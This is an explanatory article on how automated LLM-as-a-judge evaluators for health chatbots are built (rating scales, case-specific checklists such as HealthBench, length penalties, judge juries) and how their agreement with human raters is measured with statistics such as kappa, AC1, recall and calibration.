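# Automated evaluators for health care chatbots: how they are built and how they are checked against human raters

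## What an automated evaluator does and why health chatbots need one

An automated evaluator is software that grades a chatbot's answers. It uses a large language model (LLM), the same kind of program that runs the chatbot. The model reads a patient's or health worker's question and the chatbot's answer, then returns a score or a pass/fail grade. Researchers usually call this method "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers can use it to compare chatbots before release and monitor them afterwards.

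In a hypothetical case, a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what she can take for a sore knee. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen with food, at the lowest dose that helps, and adds clear advice about rest and ice. A doctor who reads the exchange fails the answer because it never mentions that ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding, but the automated evaluator gives it 4 out of 5.

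The judge model is the language model that read the answer and gave it a 4. The evaluator also includes the judge model's instructions, the criteria (the qualities it has to grade), and the rule that turns its verdicts into a final score. The criterion that matters here is the omission of important information. The doctor is an expert rater. The patient, or anyone else without medical training, would be a lay rater, and she might well have liked the answer, which is friendly, clear and to the point. The reference standard is the set of human ratings that researchers collect to test an evaluator against. This evaluator made a bad mistake if the reference standard is the doctor's verdict, but it might have looked fine if the standard were the patient's.

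Researchers have found judge models making mistakes of this sort, though in some tests only rarely. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Mayo Clinic, describes an experiment by Diekmann and colleagues with 35 answers to patients' questions, each written to contradict the medical consensus while sounding plausible. Five judge models flagged almost all of them. The single miss was an answer with a subtle error about the spread of Kyasanur Forest disease, a tick-borne infection found in India.

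### Too many answers, too few clinicians

About a third of American adults now take health questions to chatbots. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives nearly the same share, 32%, for use over the past year. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported in January that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health care each day. By July the company's figure was more than 300 million people a week, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026).

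Clinicians can read only a small fraction of the answers health chatbots give. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), Rwandan doctors and five judge models graded answers to questions from community health workers. The doctors earned about $9.17 per response, while the most expensive judge model cost about $0.12, some 75 times less. At those rates, grading one answer a day for each of ChatGPT's 40 million daily health users would cost about $367 million with doctors and $5 million with the model. Even if doctors graded only one in a thousand of those answers, they would have to read 40,000 a day, at a cost of $367,000. The cost would probably be higher in most other countries, since Rwanda is a low-income country.

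Time is also a constraint. In one project that Genovese and colleagues review, a clinician needed about six hours to grade 94 sets of medical questions and answers, but only about 35 minutes with a judge model's help. The work also continues after a chatbot passes its first test. Williams and colleagues argue for constant monitoring because a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so a safe answer now does not guarantee a safe one later.

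The 12 cents covers only running the model. Clinicians still have to decide what a good answer is and grade the sample used to test the evaluator, and the field has not agreed on what a good answer is. *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation*, a 2025 review by Hua and Xia, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating health chatbots. It found 11 competing frameworks with a total of 356 questions, of which 271 remained after the reviewers removed duplicates and irrelevant items.

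### From exam questions to judge models

Early tests of medical language models used the multiple-choice exams that doctors take. A computer can mark these instantly, but real patients don't come with a list of possible answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that fixed-answer tests miss much of the ambiguity of real practice.

For free text, developers turned to word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which came from research on machine translation and summarization. These scores measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a text written by an expert. If the expert wrote "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin", a chatbot that writes "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin" scores well because it reproduces five of the six words. A chatbot that writes "Avoid that painkiller because your blood thinner makes bleeding more likely" gives the right advice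 but scores poorly because it shares no words with the expert's sentence.

Google's researchers evaluated their medical models Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2 differently, by having people rate free-text answers on separate criteria. Later studies have borrowed freely from their list. The version that Williams and colleagues adapted for Rwanda has eleven criteria. Six concern the content (agreement with medical consensus, comprehension of the question, knowledge, reasoning, irrelevant material, and omissions), and two concern the possible severity of harm and its likelihood. The other three are clear communication, understanding of the local context, and potential for demographic bias. A doctor can give the warfarin answer full marks for clarity and still rate it as harmful, a distinction that is lost in an overlap score. The drawback is that a person has to do the rating.

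In 2023 several groups tried using a language model for that job. One of the first methods was G-Eval, developed by Liu and colleagues and described by Genovese and colleagues. The judge model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, first wrote out steps for applying a criterion and then filled in a form with its rating. G-Eval then weighted each possible rating by the probability the model gave it. If the model put 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 3, the final score was 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6. These fractional scores could separate texts that would otherwise have tied. On a set of summaries, G-Eval's scores correlated with human ratings at up to 0.514, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. This was the highest correlation of the methods compared, but still far too low for G-Eval to replace the human raters.

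The same year, Zheng and colleagues compared judge models with human raters on general chat answers, and the result made the method popular. The models agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

These are early results, and they apply only partly to medicine. Developers have since replaced the judge models several times. More importantly, people can often tell which of two holiday itineraries or cover letters is better, but a rater won't notice that a chatbot's answer omits a drug interaction unless they already know about it.

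Health researchers nevertheless adopted the method quickly. Li and colleagues searched five databases for studies of judge models in health care from January 2023 to February 2026 and kept 134. Seven dated from 2024, 81 from 2025, and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The largest group, 54 studies, concerned support for clinical decisions, which the reviewers took to include mental health counseling. Another 28 dealt with clinical text such as notes and summaries, 24 with medical question answering, and 22 with communication, mostly with patients. OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies, and the most common single judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Much of the published evidence therefore describes judge models that are no longer current. These counts also measure research activity, not how many hospitals or companies run such evaluators day to day.

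### Three formats for a verdict

Most evaluators score one response at a time, with a judge model rating the answer on each criterion, usually from 1 to 5. When the same general criteria apply to every answer, researchers call this a rating scale. Scores show degrees, so a developer can see whether a chatbot's answers are getting a little clearer from one version to the next. But a 4 has no fixed meaning, and a judge model may consistently give a 4 where a doctor gives a 3. A steady tendency to score higher or lower than the human raters is called an offset. Williams and colleagues saw offsets in both directions, with one judge model mostly lenient and another mostly harsh.

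An evaluator can also have its judge model read two chatbots' answers to the same question and pick the better one. Repeating this over many questions gives each chatbot a win rate. This avoids the problem of deciding what a 4 means, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good enough. If two chatbots both recommend ibuprofen to the woman on warfarin, one of them still wins. Some judge models also favor whichever answer comes first, so researchers commonly run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

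The remaining format is pass or fail. The judge model decides whether an answer meets a criterion, or whether it is safe. HealthBench, OpenAI's large test of health conversations, works this way, and many of its criteria are written for a single case. For the knee question, a criterion might be that the answer warns about bleeding. A list of yes-or-no criteria written for one question or conversation is called a case-specific checklist. Pass-or-fail verdicts suit decisions that are themselves yes or no, such as whether to send an answer to a doctor for review. They also distinguish two kinds of error that average scores hide. Failing a good answer wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but if the evaluator passes a dangerous answer, nobody looks at it again. The most important measure for monitoring is therefore recall, the share of truly bad responses that the evaluator flags.

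Applying a cut-off turns a score into a pass or fail, and comparing two scores gives a preference or a tie. These conversions cannot be reversed, so even a high win rate does not show that the answers were safe.

### Four things "trustworthy" can mean

When researchers call an evaluator reliable, valid or aligned with experts, they may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

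Researchers usually check an automated evaluator by having people grade the same responses and comparing the results, so it matters who those people are. A doctor or pharmacist should decide whether an answer leaves out a drug interaction, while patients are better placed to say whether they understood it. Williams and colleagues wanted judgments typical of frontline care in Rwanda, so they recruited six general practitioners from a district hospital there and had pairs of them discuss their scores until they were no more than a point apart. This tested the judge models against a local consensus, not against doctors in general or the range of opinion among them. The choice of standard can change the result substantially. Li and colleagues cite a study in which the same evaluator agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of the experts only 51%.

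Agreement with experts is also a limited measure because experts miss errors. Genovese and colleagues report that, in the project with the 94 sets of questions and answers, the judge model caught errors that the human reviewers had overlooked, such as an answer about asthma that included drugs that do not treat it. An agreement study would count those catches against the evaluator. Researchers can avoid this problem with a planted-error test, in which they put a known mistake into an answer, as Diekmann and colleagues did with Kyasanur Forest disease, so that the right verdict does not depend on anyone's rating.

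A separate claim is that the evaluator gives the same verdict when it scores the same response twice. This is the easiest claim to check, because researchers can rerun the evaluator without human raters. Judge models tend to be consistent on this test, and those in the Rwandan study gave nearly identical scores over three runs. They are less consistent when their instructions change slightly. Li and colleagues describe an automated examiner for medical students that marked leniently until its makers told it to be stricter. Repeatability is worth little on its own, because an evaluator that gave every answer a 4 would be perfectly repeatable. If most of the answers deserved a 4, it would also agree with the doctors fairly often.

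Another claim is that the evaluator is not swayed by irrelevant features, such as an answer's length, its confident tone, its position in a pair, or the identity of the model that wrote it. In an early example of such bias, G-Eval, with GPT-4 as the judge model, scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above summaries by people even where human raters preferred the human ones. Ordinary agreement studies are poor at isolating these effects, because long answers are often better as well. An experiment that changes only the feature in question isolates them better. Researchers can pad an answer with empty sentences, or swap the order of a pair, and see whether the verdict changes.

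The last claim is that the scores predict what happens to patients, and it is the one patients would care about most. A rater who marks the likelihood of harm is making a forecast after reading an answer. The rating doesn't show whether the woman with the sore knee took the ibuprofen or phoned her clinic first. User satisfaction doesn't establish the claim either. In the Pew survey, 47% of those who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% called it unhelpful, but people judge helpfulness by what they can see in an answer. Testing the claim requires following real users over time and comparing their outcomes with the scores.

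Few researchers have done this. Most of the evidence in the review by Li and colleagues is retrospective, drawn from archived cases, benchmark questions, or comparisons with expert ratings. As a next step, they propose running evaluators in "silent mode", where the evaluator grades live cases without showing clinicians its verdicts or affecting anyone's care. They think evaluators that influence clinical decisions may then need trials.

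## How evaluators are built: rating scales, checklists, reference answers and juries

Most of the work in building an evaluator is deciding what to include in the judge model's input besides the question and the chatbot's answer. The input may add only the name of a criterion and a rating scale. It may also include scoring rules, graded examples, a list of points that a good answer should contain, or an expert's own answer. The less the input includes, the more the model's verdict depends on medical knowledge from its training.

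### Rating scales, examples and scoring rules

A general rating scale takes little work to write because it needs only one set of instructions, such as "rate the completeness of this answer from 1 to 5". It also works for questions that nobody foresaw, so it suits monitoring a live chatbot. But the instructions don't list the facts that each answer should contain. If an answer fails to mention a drug's interaction with warfarin, the judge model has to recall the interaction unprompted and decide how many points to deduct.

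Written scoring rules determine how many points an answer gets. A rule might, for instance, cap the score at 2 for any answer with a dangerous omission. Developers can also add graded examples, which are answers that experts have already scored. Genovese and colleagues tried both in their project with 94 sets of medical questions and answers. Their judge model, GPT-4o, scored answers from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including medical accuracy, completeness and succinctness. They report a mean absolute error (the average distance between the model's score and the clinician's) of 1.20 with the first instructions, 0.94 with graded examples and 0.62 with scoring guidelines.

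If the clinician's scores had been spread evenly from 0 to 3, an evaluator that always answered 2 would have been off by 1.0 on average. By that comparison, the first version was worse than a fixed guess and the last was clearly better, though still off by more than half a point on a four-step scale. Only one reviewer supplied the human scores, so part of the gain may come from matching that person's habits. A drop in error like this is also stronger evidence of improvement if researchers measure it on answers they did not use while rewriting the instructions.

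Detailed guidelines also helped in a study of 859 online counseling sessions that Genovese and colleagues review, raising the judge models' average correlation with human raters by about 24%. The gain was largest on a vague item, whether counselor and client liked each other, where GPT-4's correlation rose by 76%. Examples are less dependable. When Croxford and colleagues added them to the instructions for grading summaries of patient records, GPT-4o and some other models did worse. An example shows what a score of 2 looked like in one case, and the model may generalize from the wrong feature of it.

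### Yes-or-no questions

Even with good rules, a score from 1 to 5 combines several questions. A 3 for completeness could mean that the answer left out one vital warning or three minor tips. In August 2025 Google announced an alternative called Adaptive Precise Boolean rubrics, which replaces broad ratings with yes-or-no questions tailored to each query. Google compared it with Likert scales, the standard stepped ratings, on questions about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Raters using the yes-or-no questions agreed with one another more closely and needed less than half the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google launches LLM evaluation tool for health data*. The yes-or-no scores also changed more when the researchers withheld patient data from the chatbot, which makes its answers worse in ways that are easy to overlook.

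Those are a company's figures for its own method, from one area of medicine. The format doesn't guarantee agreement, either. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of how to grade students' written answers, three to five people marked yes-or-no items in medical tasks. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.08 on one item about treatment to 1.00 on others. Agreement depends a lot on how an item is worded. "Does the answer warn about bleeding?" leaves much less room for opinion than "Is the treatment advice appropriate?", which is really a two-step rating scale.

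### HealthBench and its scoring rule

Someone can only ask about bleeding if they already know that bleeding is the issue. To address this, OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, had 262 physicians from 60 countries write a separate checklist for each of its 5,000 conversations, for a total of 48,562 criteria. OpenAI generated some of the conversations with AI and got others from people who were trying to get chatbots to make mistakes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The users in the conversations are a mix of lay people and health workers. A typical checklist has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar Chinese test from Alibaba.

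The chatbot under test writes the next reply in a conversation. The judge model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's original version of HealthBench, reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the reply meets it. OpenAI checked these verdicts against those of physicians. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 16% awareness of context, such as asking for missing information. The rest cover communication and following instructions.

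Each criterion carries points, positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should not. The score for one reply is:

score = points of all criteria met ÷ total points of the positive criteria

The example below, with invented criteria and points, shows how a checklist might be used to score the answer that recommended ibuprofen to the woman on warfarin.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
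|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +10 | No | 0 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller or a call to a pharmacist | +5 | No | 0 |
| Gives sound advice about rest and ice | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| Is easy for a patient to follow | +2 | Yes | +2 |
| Recommends ibuprofen or a similar drug | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer earns 3 + 2 − 8 = −3 points out of a possible 20, or −15%. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer did the harmful thing. Individual replies can score below zero because HealthBench limits only the final average to between 0 and 100%. The same answer scored 4 out of 5 on the rating scale, and the checklist does better because its writer had already thought of the bleeding.

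The rule is weak because points for meeting some criteria can offset penalties for harmful advice. Suppose a fuller answer met all four positive criteria but listed ibuprofen as an option for bad days. It would score (20 − 8) ÷ 20, or 60%. A blunt reply saying only that she must not take ibuprofen, because with warfarin it can cause serious bleeding, would earn 10 points for the warning and 2 for clarity, and so would also score 60%.

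ClinConsensus addresses the related problem of answers that pick up scattered points but miss the substance. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, and an answer gets no credit until it meets 10 of them. Meeting 10 earns 1/21 of full credit, and meeting 20 earns 11/21. GPT-5.2, the best of the 11 chatbots tested, met 52.1% of the criteria but scored only 32.9% under the threshold rule. Across all the chatbots, answers met 60% of generic criteria, such as including a suitable disclaimer, but only 39% of criteria about the clinical content of the case. ClinConsensus has no negative points, so dangerous advice lowers a score no more than any other failed criterion. Zheng and colleagues leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

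A checklist score depends partly on the judge model, because different models may apply the same criteria differently. When Inspect Evals reran all 5,000 HealthBench conversations with GPT-4o mini as the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 in OpenAI's paper. GPT-4o scored 0.32 both times. HealthBench scores are therefore hard to compare unless the same judge produced them.

### The length penalty

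Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so a chatbot can raise its score by including more. OpenAI added a correction for this in HealthBench Professional, a harder test from April 2026 with 525 tasks from clinicians' work. According to a physician's summary, OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), 190 physicians in 50 countries built the test. One physician wrote the conversation and the checklist, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points, another reviewed them, and a final round settled any doubts. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical tests, kept HealthBench Professional but dropped the original HealthBench because it no longer separated the models well enough.

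The correction is a simple formula:

adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (length − 2,000)

Here s is the checklist score as a fraction and length is the number of characters in the answer. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, gives this formula and credits it to OpenAI's paper. *MDIA* (2026), on a diagnostic system, gives the same coefficient and cites Appendix B.1 of OpenAI's paper. On a 100-point scale, the adjustment is 1.47 points per 500 characters, the same figure as in the OpenMFM summary. The summary mentions only a penalty above 2,000 characters, but the formula also rewards answers below that length. For example, *MeditronFO* (2026) applied the same rule to the original HealthBench, and the score of a model whose answers averaged 1,644 characters rose from 26.0 to 27.0.

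The length penalty is meant to stop developers from raising scores by padding answers, and its size seems to fit that aim. OpenMFM reports that moving OpenAI's models from a low to a medium verbosity setting lengthened their answers by about 1,300 characters and raised their scores by 3.9 points. The formula deducts 3.8 points for that much added length. The deduction is large for chatbots that write long answers. Claude Opus 5's score on HealthBench Professional fell from 73.4% to 59.8% after the deduction, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which implies that its answers averaged about 6,600 characters. MeditronFO's extra medical training appeared to lift one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points, but the gain shrank to 4.6 once the developers adjusted for its longer answers.

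MDIA's developers responded to the length penalty by telling their system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which cut its average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789 and improved its score. They also found that answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest checklist scores, because they left out required content. The penalty shouldn't discourage necessary warnings, because a 120-character sentence about bleeding would lose about a third of a point for length and earn 50 points on the warfarin checklist.

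The relationship between answer length and score varies from test to test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated it for its own test by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters, about twice OpenAI's figure, and the researchers warned that adjusting for this does not remove the influence of length. Deducting a fixed number of points per character also penalizes filler and useful detail equally. The adjustment doesn't show whether judge models prefer long answers simply because they are long, which would require a separate experiment.

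### Who writes the checklist

Physicians' time is the main resource needed to write a good checklist. For ClinConsensus, writing one case with its criteria and expert answer took 8 to 16 hours, and an independent review took another 2 to 4. A language model can draft a checklist in seconds, so it is important to know whether its checklists are worse than those physicians write.

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared checklists written by clinicians with checklists written by an AI model on 823 patient encounters. The checklists were used to grade clinical notes written by an AI system called Hyperscribe, but the method can also be applied to chatbot answers. Two clinicians each wrote a checklist for every encounter, and OpenAI's o3 model wrote a third. The clinicians' checklists counted only if they passed a test, which o3's did not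 have to pass. The clinician first picked the best and worst of several notes, and a judge model using the checklist then had to score the best one higher in every combination of three repeated runs. Of the 5,797 checklists that clinicians created, 3,060 passed.

The researchers then had a judge model apply all three checklists to ten notes per encounter, and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. At a tau of 0.5, two checklists put about three in four pairs of notes in the same order. For the first four versions of Hyperscribe, two clinicians' checklists agreed more with each other (median tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than with the model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between the model's checklists and the clinicians', but only 0.38 to 0.43 between the two clinicians' checklists. A clinician's checklist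 cost about $29.50 and the model's about two cents.

Much of the change came from a fall in agreement between the clinicians' checklists, which weakens the case for letting the model write them. The later notes were better, with a median score of about 95%, so there was little difference between them to rank. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the model's checklists also improved. That is hard to reconcile with their method, since o3 wrote only one checklist per encounter and the same one was used for every version. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and paid for the clinicians' work.

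Shah and colleagues point out that two checklists can rank notes similarly even though they contain different criteria. They recommend using the cheaper, model-written checklists for broad routine testing and checking them against the clinician-written ones. For health chatbots, the danger is that a model may write a sensible checklist for the knee question but leave out warfarin. The judge model would then have no criterion for failing the answer.

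A third option is to derive the criteria from clinical guidelines. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because physicians chose the criteria and the points without giving a clear reason for either. Its system automatically generates positive and negative criteria from published guidelines and the evidence behind them, so a reader can trace each criterion to a source. However, guidelines leave out much of what patients ask about.

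### Reference answers

An evaluator can also give the judge model an expert's answer to compare with the chatbot's. Genovese and colleagues cite research in which judge models struggled even with objective criteria until they were given an answer written by a person. If the expert's answer advises against ibuprofen because of a drug interaction, the judge model only has to detect that the chatbot's answer conflicts with it and doesn't have to recall the interaction.

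Reference answers work best when there is a single right answer. InclusionMed's private test uses 312 published hospital cases with the final diagnosis hidden, which the chatbot has to supply. Full marks require the correct diagnosis and no unsupported claims. Patients' questions are usually more open. One good doctor might tell the woman with the sore knee to take acetaminophen, and another might ask her to come in for an examination. A judge model that treats either answer as the only correct one will mark down the other, much as the old word-overlap scores did.

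Expert answers can also be incomplete. For ClinConsensus, physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded them with the same checklists. The answers met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria, which became the threshold. In HealthBench, physicians who answered without AI help scored 0.13. These figures partly reflect how much the checklists cover, since busy doctors don't write down every relevant point. But they also mean that a judge model shouldn't treat a point as wrong or unnecessary just because the expert left it out. A checklist can mark some points as essential and others as optional, which a single reference answer cannot do.

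### Juries

All of these designs can use several judge models instead of one. The simplest jury gives each model an equal vote or averages their scores. Genovese and colleagues describe an early example by Verga and colleagues, a panel of three smaller models from different companies. On a set of trivia questions, the panel's agreement with human raters was 0.906, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.841 for GPT-4 alone. The panel also cost roughly an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. MedHELM, a large collection of medical tests led by researchers at Stanford, similarly averages the ratings of three judge models, which rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

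Equal weights make sense when nobody knows which judge model is best. If clinicians have graded a sample of answers, developers can instead use regression to find the weights that bring the models' combined score closest to the clinicians' scores. The result might be 0.6 times the first model's score plus 0.3 times the second's, minus a constant because both models score higher than the clinicians. Adjusting scores to the human scale in this way is called calibration. It requires enough graded answers to estimate the weights and a fresh set to test them on, and the weights may no longer fit if one of the models changes.

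A jury can also deliberate, with each model receiving the others' verdicts and reasons before it gives a final verdict. This helps when one model identifies a problem that the others missed but can confirm, such as a drug interaction. But deliberation may also lead the models to agree confidently on a wrong answer, and their final verdicts are no longer independent. A more elaborate setup is not always better. When Croxford and colleagues compared several designs on summaries of patient records, single judge models that reasoned step by step or had extra training were more reliable than juries.

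Whether averaging helps depends on how the judges go wrong. Suppose that each of n judges has random errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), using three judges cuts the typical error by about 42%. With a correlation of 0.7, three judges cut it by only 11%, and no number of judges could cut it by more than 16%. Adding judges does not reduce an offset that they all share. Shared errors are likely when the models were trained on much the same text, and certain when they all use a checklist that omits the bleeding risk.

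ClinConsensus keeps the scores from its two judges separate instead of averaging them. GPT-5.1 produces the main scores, and a much smaller model trained on 52,209 physician verdicts serves as a check. Four chatbots appear in both judges' top five. Keeping the scores separate lets developers see where the judges disagree, which an average would hide.

Averaging scores can hide a judge's warning about a dangerous answer. If two judges give the warfarin answer a 4 and the third gives it a 1 because of the drug interaction, the average is still an acceptable 3, and a majority vote would also pass the answer. Suppose that three judges err independently and each misses 20% of dangerous answers. A majority vote then misses about 10%, but a rule that sends an answer to a doctor whenever any judge fails it misses less than 1%. The stricter rule also raises more false alarms. If each judge wrongly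 fails 10% of good answers, it sends 27% of them for review, compared with about 3% under a majority vote.

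## What agreement statistics can and cannot show

Researchers can use many statistics to compare an evaluator's verdicts with clinicians', and the same evaluator can look excellent on one and mediocre on another.

Suppose clinicians read 1,000 of a chatbot's responses and call 50 of them unsafe. The evaluator flags 60 responses, including 25 of the clinicians' 50.

| | Evaluator flags it | Evaluator passes it | Total |
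|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians call it unsafe | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Clinicians call it safe | 35 | 915 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

### Statistics for yes-or-no verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which the two verdicts match, here (25 + 915) ÷ 1,000, or 94%. It is easy to understand but not much use when unsafe responses are rare, because an evaluator that never flagged anything would score 95% on this sample.

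Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that luck would produce, given how often each side flags a response:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the clinicians flagged 5% of responses at random and the evaluator flagged 6%, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of responses and both pass 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%, so they would agree on 89.6% by chance. With observed agreement of 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896) = 0.42. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, as it is for the evaluator that flags nothing, and 1 when agreement is perfect.

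When almost every response is safe, chance agreement is so high that a handful of disagreements can push kappa close to zero. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid this. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no verdicts:

chance agreement = 2q(1 − q)

Here q is the average of the two flagging rates, 5.5%, so chance agreement is 0.104 and AC1 is 0.93. AC1 has a serious drawback for safety work, because the evaluator that flags nothing gets a higher AC1, 0.95.

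The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores into real differences between responses, differences between the raters' average levels, and everything else:

ICC = variance between responses ÷ (variance between responses + variance between raters + residual variance)

Researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for numerical scores. If safe counts as 0 and unsafe as 1, the ICC in the example is 0.42, practically the same as kappa.

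A rank correlation measures only whether both sides put the responses in the same order. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and then calculates an ordinary correlation:

ρ = covariance of the two sets of ranks ÷ product of their standard deviations

With only two possible verdicts there are a great many ties, and ρ comes to 0.43.

Recall is the simplest of these statistics. The evaluator caught 25 of the 50 unsafe responses, so its recall is 50%. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, is 25 ÷ 60, or 42%. The F1 score combines them:

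F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 0.45 for unsafe responses and 0.97 for safe ones, and macro F1 is their plain average, 0.71. The high score for safe responses, which is easy to achieve when 95% of responses are safe, offsets the poor score for unsafe ones.

The table below adds a third, more cautious evaluator, which flags 140 responses and catches 45 of the 50 unsafe ones.

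| | Evaluator in the example | Flags nothing | Cautious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 95% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| ICC | 0.42 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.43 | undefined | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| False alarms | 35 | 0 | 95 |

The cautious evaluator misses 5 unsafe responses instead of 25, but doctors have to review 140 responses instead of 60. Most hospitals would gladly accept the extra reviews. Kappa and macro F1 are nearly the same for the two evaluators, though, and raw agreement and AC1 are lowest for the cautious evaluator and highest for the useless one. For safety, researchers also need to report recall and the number of false alarms.

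A percentage reported as "agreement" may not measure agreement between raters. *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health Chatbot* (2026) describes a chatbot that screens emergency patients for problems such as those with housing, food and transport. A social worker, a nurse practitioner and a physician rated 27 role-played conversations on ten yes-or-no criteria. For safety, the paper reports an "agreement" of 69% and a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of −0.04. The 69% is the share of ratings that were favorable. The physician was satisfied with the chatbot's safety in 93% of the conversations, the social worker in 59% and the nurse practitioner in 56%. The kappa implies that, on average, two raters gave the same verdict about 56% of the time, which is no better than chance.

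Kappa for communication quality was also close to zero, but 80 of the 81 ratings were favorable and the raters hardly disagreed. So a kappa near zero can come from real disagreement or from a sample with almost no bad responses, and readers can tell which only if researchers publish the counts.

The safety criterion was itself part of the problem. The developers had instructed the chatbot to stop and alert staff in an emergency, but the raters expected it to ask more questions first. No evaluator could have agreed closely with both the physician and the nurse practitioner on this criterion. The team has since narrowed it to recognizing physical and mental health emergencies.

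### Good ranking, wrong level

When scores run from 1 to 5, a near miss should count for less than a large one. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty according to its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is usually the squared gap between the scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Yes-or-no disagreements are all the same size, so weighted kappa for the safety verdicts equals unweighted kappa, 0.42.

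Suppose the clinicians also score the 1,000 responses for overall quality, giving each score from 2 to 5 to 250 responses, and the evaluator scores every response exactly one point lower. Spearman's ρ is 1 because both rank the responses in the same order, but raw agreement is 0 because no scores match. Weighted kappa is 0.71 because the average squared difference between the scores is 1, compared with 3.5 expected by chance. The ICC is also 0.71.

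A developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better can tolerate an offset like this, as long as it is the same for both. But the offset matters a great deal if there is a pass mark. If responses need at least a 3 to pass, the clinicians fail 250 of them and the evaluator fails 500.

Calibration can remove the offset. One method, isotonic regression, takes responses that clinicians have graded and finds the average clinician score for each score the evaluator gives. Wherever that average drops as the evaluator's score rises, the method merges neighboring groups until the averages no longer fall. The result is a conversion table, which in this case turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3, 3 into 4 and 4 into 5. The method also works when the offset varies along the scale, as with an evaluator that is harsh only about good answers. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical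 Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) used isotonic regression on a South African jury that scored hospital diagnoses too low. The calibration shrank the offset but left the rank correlation about the same.

Calibration can do no more than that, because a conversion table gives all responses with the same evaluator score the same calibrated score and never reverses their order. If the evaluator gives a 4 to an answer that recommends ibuprofen to a woman on warfarin, and a 3 to a dull but safe answer, the dangerous answer will still score at least as high as the safe one after calibration. Even if clinicians generally prefer the evaluator's 3s to its 4s, isotonic regression will only give both groups the same score. Calibration also cannot identify the 25 unsafe responses that the evaluator passed, because 915 safe responses received the same verdict.

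### Matching humans, and equivalence tests

None of these statistics has a natural pass mark, so a common standard is the level of agreement between humans. If an evaluator agrees with doctors as well as doctors agree with one another, replacing a doctor with the evaluator would seem to lose nothing. The 2023 comparison that made judge models popular relied on this argument.

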